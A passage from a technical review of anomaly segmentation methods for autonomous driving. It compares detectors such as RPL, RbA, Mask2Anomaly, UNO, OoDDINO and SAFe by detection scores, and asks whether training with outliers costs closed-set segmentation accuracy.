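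In March 2026, cDNP still compared well on the hidden test images. OpenCodePapers, an unofficial and incomplete list of published results, ranks the retrained version of cDNP first and the original third. The second-place network was trained on artificially generated outliers and additional street photographs, and has an AP of 69.4% and an FPR95 of only 2.0%.

Many newer papers report scores on the public validation images instead, and these tend to be higher. On Lost & Found, the AP of PEBAL, SynBoost and standardized max logits was 5 to 15 points lower on the test images than on the validation ones. A new validation score above 62.2% therefore doesn't show that a detector beats cDNP.

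Yan and Elger add a detector to a finished Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole masks and a class for each. They look for gaps in the mask for "road" and pass each gap to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If CLIP matches the gap well to a known class, such as "car", the gap gets a low anomaly score. The method needs no training, but it relies on specific numbered outputs of one trained network, such as the twentieth output for the road. A developer with a different network would have to find the corresponding outputs.

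In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) revive the idea behind learned embedding density by training normalizing flows on features from frozen DINOv3 encoders, which learned from large numbers of unlabelled images. They then use SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects, to average the scores within each object and suppress alarms on regions such as road and sky. The SAM3 step also works with other detectors. They tried it on PixOOD, which uses a frozen encoder, and on UNO, which trains the segmentation network itself to recognise outliers.

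The table combines validation results, in percent, from both papers. SynBoost's AP on Lost & Found is higher here than the 55.1% its developers report.

| Detector | Weights | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | Unchanged | 60.6 | 31.0 | 66.4 | 25.6 |
| Road gaps and CLIP | Unchanged | 67.4 | 11.2 | 65.4 | 31.6 |
| PixOOD | Frozen encoder | 40.6 | 8.9 | 96.6 | 0.2 |
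| PixOOD with SAM3 | Frozen encoder | 73.1 | 5.2 | 95.9 | 0.5 |
| SAFe without SAM3 | Frozen encoders | 60.4 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| SAFe | Frozen encoders | 81.3 | 11.0 | 99.6 | 0.004 |
| PEBAL | Retrained | 58.8 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 1.5 |
| UNO | Retrained | 81.8 | 1.3 | 98.0 | 0.04 |
| UNO with SAM3 | Retrained | 89.1 | 1.1 | 99.4 | 0.01 |

On Static, SAFe now performs about as well as the retrained networks. On Lost & Found, it has a far higher AP than PEBAL, but when both use SAM3, UNO leads SAFe by eight points in AP and by even more in FPR95. SAM3 raised SAFe's FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. One possible reason is that the mask for "road" sometimes covers an obstacle, which then gets the lowest score in the image.

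However, a frozen network need not be at a disadvantage. *OoDDINO* (2025), which builds on a module trained with outliers alongside a frozen segmentation network, reports an AP of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 0.06% on Lost & Found. The gap has also largely closed on SegmentMeIfYouCan. In *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024) freeze a segmentation network and train a small module on pasted outliers to estimate whether a pixel is known or unknown. In the comparison by Delić and colleagues, this module has an AP of 94.4% on the obstacle images and 95.6% on the anomaly images, compared with 95.5% and 95.9% for SAFe and 93.2% and 96.3% for UNO.

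SAFe can also label the known classes with its flows, but this is less accurate than ordinary segmentation. On the static images of ISSU, a dataset that labels both known classes and anomalies, its mIoU was 64.5%, while the best network in the comparison had 73.8%. Taking the labels from a separate segmentation network avoids this loss but adds to the running time. SAFe already takes 7.7 seconds per image on an RTX A6000, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that.

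Other detectors with frozen encoders can run much faster. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) cut PixOOD's time per image from 109 milliseconds to 5.5 with a small encoder on a desktop graphics card. On an embedded computer, the time fell from 240 milliseconds to 13. These times are for images reduced to 640 pixels in width, but the paper's AP of 87.5% on the original Lost & Found dataset is for images 2,048 pixels wide. On railway images, the small encoder's AP fell from 46.8% at 896 pixels to 39.5% at 640.

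The 87.5% also covers only the road region. Over the whole image, AP fell to 0.2%, which de Martino and colleagues attribute to false alarms away from the road. Some of these detections may be real unknown objects, since the original labels cover little beyond the obstacles and the road. Differences in the scored region might also explain why published results for PixOOD conflict. *LARAD* (2026) reports an AP of 93.6% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, while Delić and colleagues report 40.6%.

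## Residual pattern learning: a trained module beside a frozen network

Meta-OoD and PEBAL improved detection by training on outlier images, but both changed the segmentation network. Residual pattern learning (RPL) uses similar outliers but trains only an added block. Liu and colleagues, who developed RPL, consider any loss of segmentation accuracy in exchange for detection "unacceptable", and their design makes such a loss impossible because the segmentation network stays frozen.

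### Two outputs from one network

RPL builds on DeepLabv3+, which labels an image x in three stages. An encoder turns the image into a coarse map with 4,096 numbers, or features, at each position. A block called ASPP (atrous spatial pyramid pooling) examines each position together with its surroundings at several distances and condenses the result to 256 numbers. The segmentation head combines these with finer detail from the encoder's early layers and computes the 19 logits. Leaving out the finer detail, this is

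class output = head( ASPP( encoder(x) ) )

The added block, B, has the same structure as ASPP and starts from its trained weights. It reads the same encoder features and computes a correction. The network adds the correction to the features that enter the head, and the same head processes the sum:

score output = head( ASPP( encoder(x) ) + B( encoder(x) ) )

Liu and colleagues take each pixel's label from the class output. They use the score output only to calculate the free energy, which they smooth to get the anomaly score. During training, errors in the score output pass back through the head to B, but only B's weights change.

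The formula for the class output doesn't contain B, so training B leaves every pixel's label, and therefore closed-set mIoU, unchanged. This requires freezing the whole network, including the running averages in its normalisation layers, which can drift during training even when the weights do not change.

A developer might take the labels from the score output too, to save computation, but would lose this guarantee. Suppose the frozen network gives a fence pixel logits of 3.0 for fence and 2.8 for wall, with negligible evidence for other classes, and the correction changes them to 2.7 and 2.9. The free energy rises only from −3.6 to −3.5, so the anomaly score hardly changes, but the label switches from fence to wall. Training discourages such switches on known pixels but doesn't rule them out, so the developer would have to measure the mIoU of the score output, as for a retrained network.

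### How the block learns

The training images are Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects. The main loss is

L = L_known + 0.05 · L_outlier

On known pixels, the loss compares the score output with the class output rather than with the human label. One term penalises differences in predicted class, and another penalises differences in softmax entropy. The trained module therefore learns to leave the frozen network's predictions on known pixels unchanged, even where they are wrong.

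On outlier pixels, RPL uses Liu and colleagues' positive energy loss, max(−E, 0), where E is the free energy. An energy of −4.2 gives a loss of 4.2, and an energy of zero or above gives no loss. Training thus lowers the evidence for all known classes on the pasted objects until E reaches zero.

PEBAL's energy loss has two thresholds that developers must tune. It also covers the known pixels, which far outnumber the outliers and can dominate training. Liu and colleagues trained B with three different outlier losses and compared AP on the 30 validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track. AP was 71.4% with PEBAL's energy loss, 80.9% with entropy maximisation and 92.4% with the positive energy loss. The differences were smaller on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, where AP was 51.5%, 52.1% and 56.9% respectively. Adding the entropy term for known pixels to the positive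 energy loss raised AP on those images to 63.7%.

These losses treat every pixel separately. Liu and colleagues argue that this is why earlier detectors often fail when the surroundings change, for example from a city to a country road. They therefore add a contrastive loss, which compares pixels with each other. An extra layer turns B's features at sampled pixels into vectors. Training makes vectors of the same kind (both known or both outlier) more similar and vectors of different kinds less similar. For a vector v, another vector p of the same kind and the vectors n of the other kind, the loss is

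−log( exp(v·p/τ) / ( exp(v·p/τ) + Σ_n exp(v·n/τ) ) )

with τ = 0.1. If v·p is 0.9 and v·n is 0.6 for a single n, the loss is only 0.05. If the two values are swapped, it is 3.05.

The vectors v come from street scenes with pasted objects, but p and n can also come from whole COCO photographs, whose backgrounds count as known. This teaches B that an unfamiliar background is not an anomaly. With both sources, the contrastive loss raised AP from 63.7% to 70.6% on Lost & Found and from 63.0% to 71.6% on RoadAnomaly. Used alone, each source helped most on the dataset it resembled. Street scenes gave an AP of 67.4% on Lost & Found and 62.6% on RoadAnomaly, while COCO photographs gave 56.8% and 69.9%.

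### A matched comparison with retraining

Liu and colleagues compared RPL with earlier methods using the same DeepLabv3+ network with the WideResNet38 encoder. They measured closed-set accuracy on the Cityscapes test images. The table gives the change in mIoU in points and the detection results, in percent, on the hidden test images of Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

| Method | Segmentation network | Change in mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Anomaly track AP | Obstacle track AP |
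|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | Frozen | 0 | 43.22 | 15.79 | 72.59 | 56.44 | 71.34 |
| Meta-OoD | Retrained | −0.95 | 29.96 | 35.14 | 86.55 | 85.47 | 85.07 |
| PEBAL | Retrained | −1.27 | 44.17 | 7.58 | 92.38 | 49.14 | 4.98 |
| RPL | Frozen | 0 | 53.99 | 2.27 | 95.96 | 83.49 | 85.93 |

Meta-OoD's loss of about one point of mIoU on the validation images could have been misleading, because the network had trained on those images. The loss on the test images is about the same, so the validation result did not greatly understate the loss, at least on streets like those in Cityscapes.

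Tian and colleagues reported a loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points for PEBAL, while Zhang and colleagues found 1.5. The new figure of 1.27 supports the higher estimate. Four of PEBAL's developers were on the team that reported it, so the larger loss is probably not due to unfamiliarity with the method, although the team did have an interest in showing that RPL improves on PEBAL.

The 0.32-point gap between PEBAL and Meta-OoD is too small to rank them because it is smaller than the variation Chan and colleagues found between repeated runs of Meta-OoD. The comparison also lacks a network fine-tuned without outliers, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the fine-tuning itself. The frozen designs need no such control because their zero drop follows from how the labels are computed.

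De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed that RPL did not change closed-set accuracy. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, they trained RPL with three different sets of outliers, and Cityscapes validation mIoU was 90.94% before training and after each run. Two methods that fine-tune the segmentation network changed it slightly.

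Liu and colleagues also attached RPL to a DenseNet-based network for the simulated StreetHazards images, where closed-set mIoU was 65.0%. DenseHybrid, which started from the same weights but retrained the network with outliers, reached 63.0%, so retraining seems to have lowered mIoU by two percentage points here.

### Detection without retraining

RPL has the best result in every detection column of the table except the anomaly track, where Meta-OoD is two points ahead. A single trained version of RPL also does well on all five datasets, whereas PEBAL fails on the obstacle track and Meta-OoD does poorly on Lost & Found. The nearest-neighbour detector cDNP, which also keeps the network frozen, has a higher AP than RPL on Lost & Found (62.2%) and uses no outliers, but its FPR95 of 8.9% is almost four times RPL's.

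These results show that a frozen network can match or beat retrained ones, but they don't isolate the effect of freezing, because RPL also uses a different loss. Liu and colleagues came closer in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a method, by training B with entropy maximisation, the loss behind Meta-OoD. On the Lost & Found validation images, this version had an AP of 52.1% and an FPR95 of 5.0%, while Meta-OoD, which retrains the whole network, had an AP of 41.3% and an FPR95 of 37.7%. However, Meta-OoD had the higher AP on both the obstacle track (94.1% against 80.9%) and the anomaly track (80.1% against 60.8%).

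The reversal might arise because Meta-OoD trains on whole COCO photographs, while B was trained only on objects pasted into city streets. Whole photographs also helped on unfamiliar roads in the contrastive experiment. The ablation therefore does not clearly show that freezing the network makes detection worse.

RPL's lead also depends on the encoder. With ResNet101, its AP on the Lost & Found validation images was 60.1%, about the same as PEBAL's 59.8%. With MobileNet, a small encoder for devices with little computing power, RPL raised AP from 6.3% to 48.5%, but FPR95 was still 20.8%. The trained module can only use features from the frozen encoder, and a weak encoder may not separate an obstacle from the road well enough.

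### Why the correction goes through the frozen head

In a simpler design, the block would output an anomaly score directly. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same block as an independent classifier, without adding its output to the segmentation network's features. The table shows validation results in percent. Both versions use the positive energy loss, without the entropy term or the contrastive loss.

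| Dataset | AP, correction through the head | AP, independent classifier | FPR95, correction through the head | FPR95, independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found | 56.9 | 32.6 | 4.5 | 17.2 |
| Static | 88.1 | 54.3 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Obstacle track | 92.4 | 83.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Anomaly track | 73.7 | 69.0 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | 57.3 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 33.7 |

The independent classifier does far worse on both Fishyscapes datasets. Liu and colleagues explain in their conference poster that the classifier has to predict anomalies directly, whereas RPL learns to influence the existing segmentation model. The frozen head already encodes what roads and cars look like, so B only has to learn where to weaken that evidence. An independent classifier has to learn the difference between known and unknown objects from the pasted examples.

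The advantage almost disappears on RoadAnomaly, where the roads look least like Cityscapes. The frozen head may be less useful there because it was trained on city streets. Independent modules can also do well on stronger networks. For instance, the likelihood-ratio module by Nayal and colleagues later reached a much higher AP than RPL on both the obstacle and anomaly tracks.

### False alarms and other costs

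The two tasks still conflict when the segmentation network is frozen. If a fence has similar features to a crate pasted into the scene as a training anomaly, training still pushes the same weights in opposite directions. In RPL, those weights belong to the added module, so the conflict may cause a false alarm on the fence but won't make the segmentation network mislabel it.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect by varying the weight of the outlier loss. A larger weight increased false alarms on Cityscapes from about 4,361 to 19,837 pixels per image, or from 0.2% to 0.9% of the about 2.1 million pixels in a full image. For comparison, fences make up slightly less than 0.9% of the training pixels. The mIoU of the class output did not change.

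RPL also draws less precise regions than Meta-OoD. On the anomaly track, on average 30% of each region RPL flags is anomalous, compared with 40% for Meta-OoD. On the obstacle track, the figures are 57% and 63%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way B imitates the frozen network on known pixels. Where the network's prediction is uncertain between fence and wall, B learns to reproduce that uncertainty, and the anomaly score stays high. They suggest reducing this uncertainty in future work.

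They describe false alarms as "orthogonal" to segmentation accuracy. This is true of the class output, which doesn't depend on the anomaly score. But if a car uses the score to discard the labels of flagged pixels, false alarms can remove correct labels.

The block's 30.89 million parameters increase the size of the segmentation network by 23% and are more than 20 times as many as PEBAL updates. The encoder runs once per image, but the head must run twice. Training takes 40 epochs, and the contrastive loss needs a graphics card with more memory.

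RPL also depends on its outlier data. De Jorge and colleagues replaced the pasted COCO objects with objects that an image generator painted onto the road, which gave them more realistic lighting and sizes. One set used the names of COCO objects, and another used 25 objects likely to appear on a street, such as garbage bags and wild animals. These are the results for RPL, in percent:

| Training outliers | Lost & Found AP | RoadAnomaly AP | Anomaly track AP | Anomaly track FPR95 |
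|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted COCO objects | 58.4 | 59.2 | 78.3 | 18.1 |
| Generated COCO objects | 69.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 46.8 |
| Generated street objects | 74.2 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 26.9 |

Using generated street objects as outliers raised AP on Lost & Found by almost 16 points, but both generated sets increased false alarms on the anomaly track. A poor choice of outliers can therefore badly weaken detection, though it can't affect the labels. The results in the first row are well below the 70.6% on Lost & Found and 71.6% on RoadAnomaly that Liu and colleagues report, even though de Jorge and colleagues used the original code with its default settings. The reason for the gap is unclear.

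The training-free detector by Yan and Elger uses no outlier data. When they give CLIP extra descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", it reaches an AP of 75.0% on Lost & Found, compared with 70.6% for RPL. But its false positive rate is also higher, with an FPR95 of 11.2% compared with 2.5% for RPL.

### OoDDINO, a detector built on RPL

*OoDDINO* keeps a trained RPL model frozen and adds modules to reduce its false alarms. Its premise is that a single threshold rarely suits a whole image, because a low threshold flags too much of the background and a high one misses parts of the anomalous object.

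The method therefore looks for whole objects first. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, draws boxes around possible anomalies. The method also gives it the segmentation network's label map, softmax entropy and softmax distance, the same kinds of information that SynBoost uses. A small network then sets two thresholds for RPL's anomaly scores, one for inside the boxes and one for outside.

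The boxes are not reliable enough to use alone. When the developers simply treated everything outside them as normal, AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 71.6% to 63.3%, because Grounding DINO missed some anomalies and raised false alarms. With the extra inputs and the two thresholds, detection improved on all four datasets below (in percent):

| Dataset | RPL AP | OoDDINO AP | RPL FPR95 | OoDDINO FPR95 |
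|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found, validation | 70.6 | 93.1 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| RoadAnomaly | 71.6 | 87.1 | 17.7 | 4.8 |
| Anomaly track, test | 83.4 | 87.3 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Obstacle track, test | 85.9 | 94.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The full system has 660 million parameters, almost four times as many as RPL with its segmentation network. Processing time rises from about 220 to 285 milliseconds per image (4.56 to 3.51 images per second). According to the paper, this is fast enough for driving if the system processes only selected frames.

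*OoDDINO* reports no closed-set mIoU. With RPL as the base, mIoU stays the same as long as the labels come from RPL's class output, because the added modules don't change the segmentation network. The paper also tests its method on RbA, which fine-tunes the segmentation network itself. Any loss of accuracy from that fine-tuning would also affect the combined system, so that version's mIoU would need to be measured separately.

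## Mask-based networks and the link between accuracy and detection

RbA changes the weights of the segmentation network, but its developers report a loss of only 0.05 points of mIoU. RbA builds on Mask2Former, the basis of five of the top seven methods on one benchmark in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues. *OoDDINO* also uses RbA as a base.

### Labelling regions instead of pixels

DeepLabv3+ classifies every pixel separately, whereas Mask2Former finds regions and then classifies them. It starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries. For each query, it computes a mask, which gives every pixel a membership value between 0 and 1, and one set of class probabilities for the whole region. These include a probability for "no object", because most images have fewer regions than queries.

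The score of a known class k at a pixel is a sum over all queries n:

score(k) = Σ_n p_n(k) · m_n(pixel)

where p_n(k) is the probability of class k for query n, and m_n is the mask value. Suppose one query has a 95% probability of road. On clear asphalt its mask value might be 0.98, which adds 0.93 to the road score. Where a box lies on the road, the mask may have a hole with a value of 0.05, and the road score drops to about 0.05. If no other mask covers the box, all 19 scores are close to zero, which softmax over the known classes would never allow. The network still labels the box "road" if 0.05 is the highest score, so the closed-set output looks the same as before.

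During training, the network assigns each class in an image to one query, so queries tend to specialise. In *RbA*, which predates the likelihood-ratio module, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) tested how independent the queries are. For each class, they removed every query except the specialised one and measured IoU again. IoU hardly changed for most classes and fell only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. They conclude that the queries act roughly like separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per class.

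### The "rejected by all" score

RbA stands for "rejected by all". Its anomaly score is

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(score(k))

where tanh is a function that maps positive numbers to values between 0 and 1. The score is highest, at zero, when every known class has a score of zero. The simpler alternative is to take the negative of the highest class score. These invented pixels show how the two differ:

| Pixel | Class scores above zero | Negative of highest score | RbA |
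|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| Border of road and sidewalk | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
| Vague background | four classes at 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| Unknown object | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When only the highest score is used, the vague background looks almost as anomalous as the unknown object, and the border looks more anomalous than the road. RbA adds up the weak scores, so only the unknown object stands out. Standardized max logits needed a separate step to suppress such false alarms at borders.

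The score fails when an object resembles a known class. In the *Supplementary Material for "RbA"* (2023), Nayal and colleagues show examples of the network labeling tractors and boats as ordinary vehicles, distant animals as pedestrians, and, with high confidence, a toy car on the road as "car".

### What fine-tuning costs RbA

RbA works without outlier data, but fine-tuning with it improves the method. Nayal and colleagues paste objects from 300 COCO images into Cityscapes scenes and add a loss that pushes all class scores down on the pasted pixels, while keeping the usual segmentation losses. Fine-tuning lasts 2,000 steps and changes only the last layers, which compute the masks and class probabilities from the queries and contain 0.21% of the network's weights.

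Nayal and colleagues also tried fine-tuning larger parts of the network. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes and AP on RoadAnomaly and the Lost & Found validation images, all in percent.

| Part fine-tuned | Share of weights | mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP | Lost & Found AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.25 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| Last layers | 0.21 | 82.20 | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| Transformer decoder | 1.93 | 80.24 | 85.1 | 72.6 |
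| Pixel decoder | 4.66 | 81.59 | 75.8 | 69.8 |
| Whole network | 100 | 80.81 | 76.0 | 73.9 |

The transformer decoder refines the queries, and the pixel decoder produces the features for the masks. Fine-tuning only the last layers raised AP on Lost & Found by almost ten points with practically no loss of mIoU. Fine-tuning everything added three more points of AP there, but lowered mIoU by 1.4 points and made results on RoadAnomaly slightly worse than with no outlier training. Fine-tuning the transformer decoder lowered mIoU more than fine-tuning the whole network, so the loss does not simply grow with the number of weights trained.

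A second experiment comes close to the test for a trade-off that the Fishyscapes table lacked. Nayal and colleagues varied the probability of pasting an object into a training image and averaged five runs for each setting:

| Probability of a pasted object | mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.28 | 84.3 |
| 10% | 82.15 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 85.7 |
| 40% | 81.27 | 85.0 |

The standard deviation of mIoU was at most 0.09 points, so the decline is larger than noise. Most of the gain in detection came at 5%, where mIoU did not fall. Going from 5% to 20% raised AP by 1.4 points and lowered mIoU by 0.7 points, a small but real trade-off. At 40%, both scores were worse than at 20%.

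Nayal and colleagues gave up some closed-set accuracy for better anomaly detection before they fine-tuned RbA, so the 82.25% baseline already includes that loss. Mask2Former normally has nine transformer decoder layers, but they use one. Extra layers raised mIoU but lowered AP and increased false alarms on RoadAnomaly, because the masks became more precise while the class probabilities became less accurate. Comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning leaves out the loss from using fewer layers.

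### The same layers with a different loss

Changing few weights is not enough to protect accuracy. Nayal and colleagues applied the losses of PEBAL and DenseHybrid to the same trained Mask2Former, with these results in percent:

| Fine-tuning | mIoU | RoadAnomaly AP | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, highest class score | 82.25 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 22.1 |
| PEBAL | 75.32 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 25.6 |
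| DenseHybrid | 80.27 | 78.6 | 36.9 | 21.1 |
| RbA | 82.20 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 6.3 |

According to the *Supplementary Material for "RbA"*, all three methods fine-tuned the same last layers with the same kind of pasted outliers, and DenseHybrid also trained an added outlier head. PEBAL lost almost seven points, compared with 0.2 to 1.5 points in the published tests on DeepLabv3+. The drop on DeepLabv3+ may have been small partly because PEBAL's loss function suits that network, and not only because PEBAL updates few weights.

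PEBAL's settings suggest why it fits Mask2Former badly. Its energy loss penalises known pixels with a free energy above −3.5 and outlier pixels with one below −2.5, but Mask2Former's class scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. With 19 classes, a pixel that scores 0 for every class has an energy of −2.94, and one that scores 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest has −3.03. Outlier pixels therefore cannot reach −2.5, and a known pixel can reach −3.5 only if about eight classes score 1 at once or several queries together push one class to 2.7. As a result, the energy loss rewards high scores for wrong classes, which the segmentation loss penalises. PEBAL also trained for 5,000 steps and used "no object" as its abstention class, although that is the normal output for most queries. A better adaptation might have lost less accuracy.

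### Mask2Anomaly and its two baselines

*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) presents Mask2Anomaly, a detector built on Mask2Former with a smaller encoder, ResNet-50. Its anomaly score is one minus the highest class score. The unmodified network reached an AP of only 10.6% on the Lost & Found validation images, so labelling regions does not guarantee good detection. However, *On Advantages of Mask-Level Recognition for Outlier-Aware Segmentation* (Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, 2023) reports that mask-level predictions help greatly even without outlier training. The encoder may explain much of the difference. Without outlier training, RbA's AP on Lost & Found was 61.0% with the transformer encoder Swin-B but 30.1% with ResNet-101.

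Rai and colleagues first changed the network's attention. In Mask2Former, each query attends only to pixels inside the mask that the previous layer predicted for it, so an anomaly outside the mask gets little attention. Mask2Anomaly adds a second attention term for the pixels outside the mask. The team then fine-tuned the network for 4,000 steps on Cityscapes scenes with pasted COCO objects. An added loss separates the scores of known and outlier pixels by a margin. According to the extended paper, *Mask2Anomaly* (2023), the ordinary segmentation losses stay in place to preserve accuracy on known classes. The team froze the encoder, which left 23 million weights to train.

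A final filter, the refinement mask, sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network is confident that it sees sky, buildings or another background class except road. It does not change any labels. The table shows each stage, in percent:

| Stage | mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 77.42 | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| With attention to the background | 80.45 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
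| After fine-tuning with outliers | 78.88 | 69.0 | 24.1 |
| With the refinement mask | 78.88 | 69.4 | 9.5 |

Rai and colleagues stress that the final mIoU is 1.46 points above that of the original Mask2Former. This is a fair comparison of two complete systems, but the effect of outlier training should be measured against the network just before that training. Against that baseline, mIoU fell by 1.57 points. The comparison with the original Mask2Former does not show this drop because it also includes the gain from the improved attention. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the encoder was trained in the plain Mask2Former but not in Mask2Anomaly.

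The net gain is also uneven across classes. Compared with plain Mask2Former, IoU for truck rose from 58.7% to 79.6%, which accounts for 1.1 points of the increase in mIoU. Nine of the 19 classes got worse, including rider (69.3% to 62.7%), bicycle (80.0% to 77.1%) and person (84.9% to 84.1%). A developer who cares most about cyclists might prefer plain Mask2Former, despite its lower mIoU. These scores do not separate the effect of the new attention from that of the outliers.

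RbA lost far less closed-set accuracy than Mask2Anomaly while fine-tuning far fewer weights. Their encoders, loss functions and outlier probabilities also differ, so these results don't show which difference is responsible. The two methods detect about equally well on the hidden test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. RbA has an AP of 90.9% on the anomaly track and 91.8% on the obstacle track, compared with 88.7% and 93.3% for Mask2Anomaly.

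### UNO and later detectors

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, object that RbA and Mask2Anomaly mix up two things, pasted outliers and regions with no object. Their method, UNO, gives outliers a class of their own. Each query then has 21 class probabilities: 19 for the known classes, one for "no object" and one for "outlier". The anomaly score of a region is

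UNO = p(outlier) − highest p(known class)

and each pixel gets the sum of these scores, weighted by the mask values. A region with 50% for outlier and 30% for car scores 0.2, and a region with 1% for outlier and 95% for car scores −0.94. The first term catches objects that resemble the training outliers. The second can catch objects that resemble neither the outliers nor any known class, because the network tends to be uncertain about them.

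The outlier class, like the void class in Fishyscapes, could replace correct labels unless the developer assigns only the 19 known classes. Even then, training could change how the known classes rank, so UNO's mIoU must be measured before and after training, like RbA's.

Other detectors leave the mask network unchanged, so its mIoU stays the same. *Objectomaly* (2025) describes Maskomaly, which finds anomalies without additional training by accepting or rejecting Mask2Former's intermediate outputs. Yan and Elger's road-gap detector also leaves the network unchanged.

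Clipomaly, from *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), also relies on CLIP and can name the unknown object as a by-product. It is an open-world segmentation method, meaning that it adds newly found categories to its list of classes. Naming objects creates a new way to lose closed-set accuracy, even if the segmentation network's weights don't change. If a system labels a truck "trailer", for example, the truck class loses those pixels. Measuring this loss would require computing mIoU on the label map that includes the new names.

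### The case that better classifiers detect unknowns better

These results suggest, at worst, a mild tension between anomaly detection and closed-set segmentation. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue nearly the opposite in *Open-Set Recognition*. They found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at recognising images of unknown ones.

In their first experiment, they trained a small network on some of a dataset's classes and tested it on images from both those classes and the withheld ones. In CIFAR-10, for example, six classes were known and four were unknown. They used three training methods on several standard datasets, each with five random choices of known classes. They measured detection performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), for which 50% is chance. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means a perfect straight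 line.

Part of that figure probably reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to spot, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. Pooling such datasets produces a correlation even if no change to a classifier improves both scores.

The second experiment avoids this problem by holding the dataset constant. Vaze and colleagues took networks of many designs trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and tested them on 1,000 other classes, either very different ("easy") or similar ("hard"). The correlation was 0.63 on the easy classes and 0.88 on the hard ones. Among ResNets of different sizes alone, it was 1.00 and 0.99. One vision transformer did not follow the trend, but it had seen some of the "unknown" categories in earlier training.

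They then improved the training of an ordinary classifier with more epochs, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from the previously published 57.7% to 82.7%, and to 83.0% with the highest logit as the score. Specialised methods lost almost all of their advantage once they received similar training. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the training and saw both accuracy and detection improve.

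Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, the usual classification loss would produce a perfectly calibrated network. A network with a lower test error should therefore be closer to that ideal, and its low confidence should be a better warning of an unknown class. The weakness of this explanation is that calibration concerns images of known classes, so a network could be perfectly calibrated on streets without animals and still be 99% sure that a tiger is a person.

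### Why both findings can be true

Vaze and colleagues compare different networks, none of which trained on outliers, whereas studies of outlier fine-tuning compare the same network before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of every network in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment by 1.5 points and raised its AUROC by ten points, the correlation across networks would stay the same, because adding or subtracting a constant does not affect it. The correlation therefore does not rule out a trade-off within each network.

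The causes differ too. A larger encoder or better training improves the features that both tasks depend on. An outlier loss changes how the network uses its existing features, which can bring the two tasks into conflict. Mask2Anomaly includes both kinds of change. The new attention raised mIoU by three points and AP by almost 22. Outlier training then raised AP by another 37 points but lowered mIoU by 1.6.

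A more accurate network may be a good starting point for a developer, but its accuracy does not show that retraining it is harmless.

### Tests of the correlation on road scenes

The link is much less consistent in road segmentation. Nayal and colleagues added street images from Mapillary Vistas to RbA's Cityscapes training data, and AP rose from 90.9% to 94.5% on the anomaly track and from 91.8% to 93.7% on the obstacle track. They take this as a sign that segmenting known classes and detecting unknown ones are positively correlated, but report no mIoU for the networks in this test. The added images may have reduced false alarms in unfamiliar places whether or not Cityscapes accuracy improved. A larger encoder, Swin-L, then raised AP on the obstacle track to 95.1% but lowered it slightly on the anomaly track.

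Their comparison of encoders could have been a more direct test, but it also lists no mIoU. It does show that weak encoders gain most from fine-tuning with outliers. On RoadAnomaly, this raised AP from 21.6% to 52.0% with WideResNet38 and from 78.5% to 85.4% with Swin-B. The weaker network remained far behind, so outliers did not make up for poor features.

Segmentation and detection scores often move in opposite directions where both are available. Adding decoder layers improved RbA's segmentation but harmed its detection. Rai and colleagues compared Mask2Former's usual attention with an older form in which queries attend to the whole image. The usual form had the higher mIoU, 77.4% against 76.4%, but about half the AP on Lost & Found, 10.6% against 20.3%. The network comparisons by Galesso and colleagues and by Bevandić and colleagues include similar cases.

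SynBoost's lighter version was worse at both tasks, as Vaze and colleagues would predict, but it used both a weaker image generator and a weaker segmentation network. The next section covers DriveOSS, where closed-set accuracy does not predict open-set results either.

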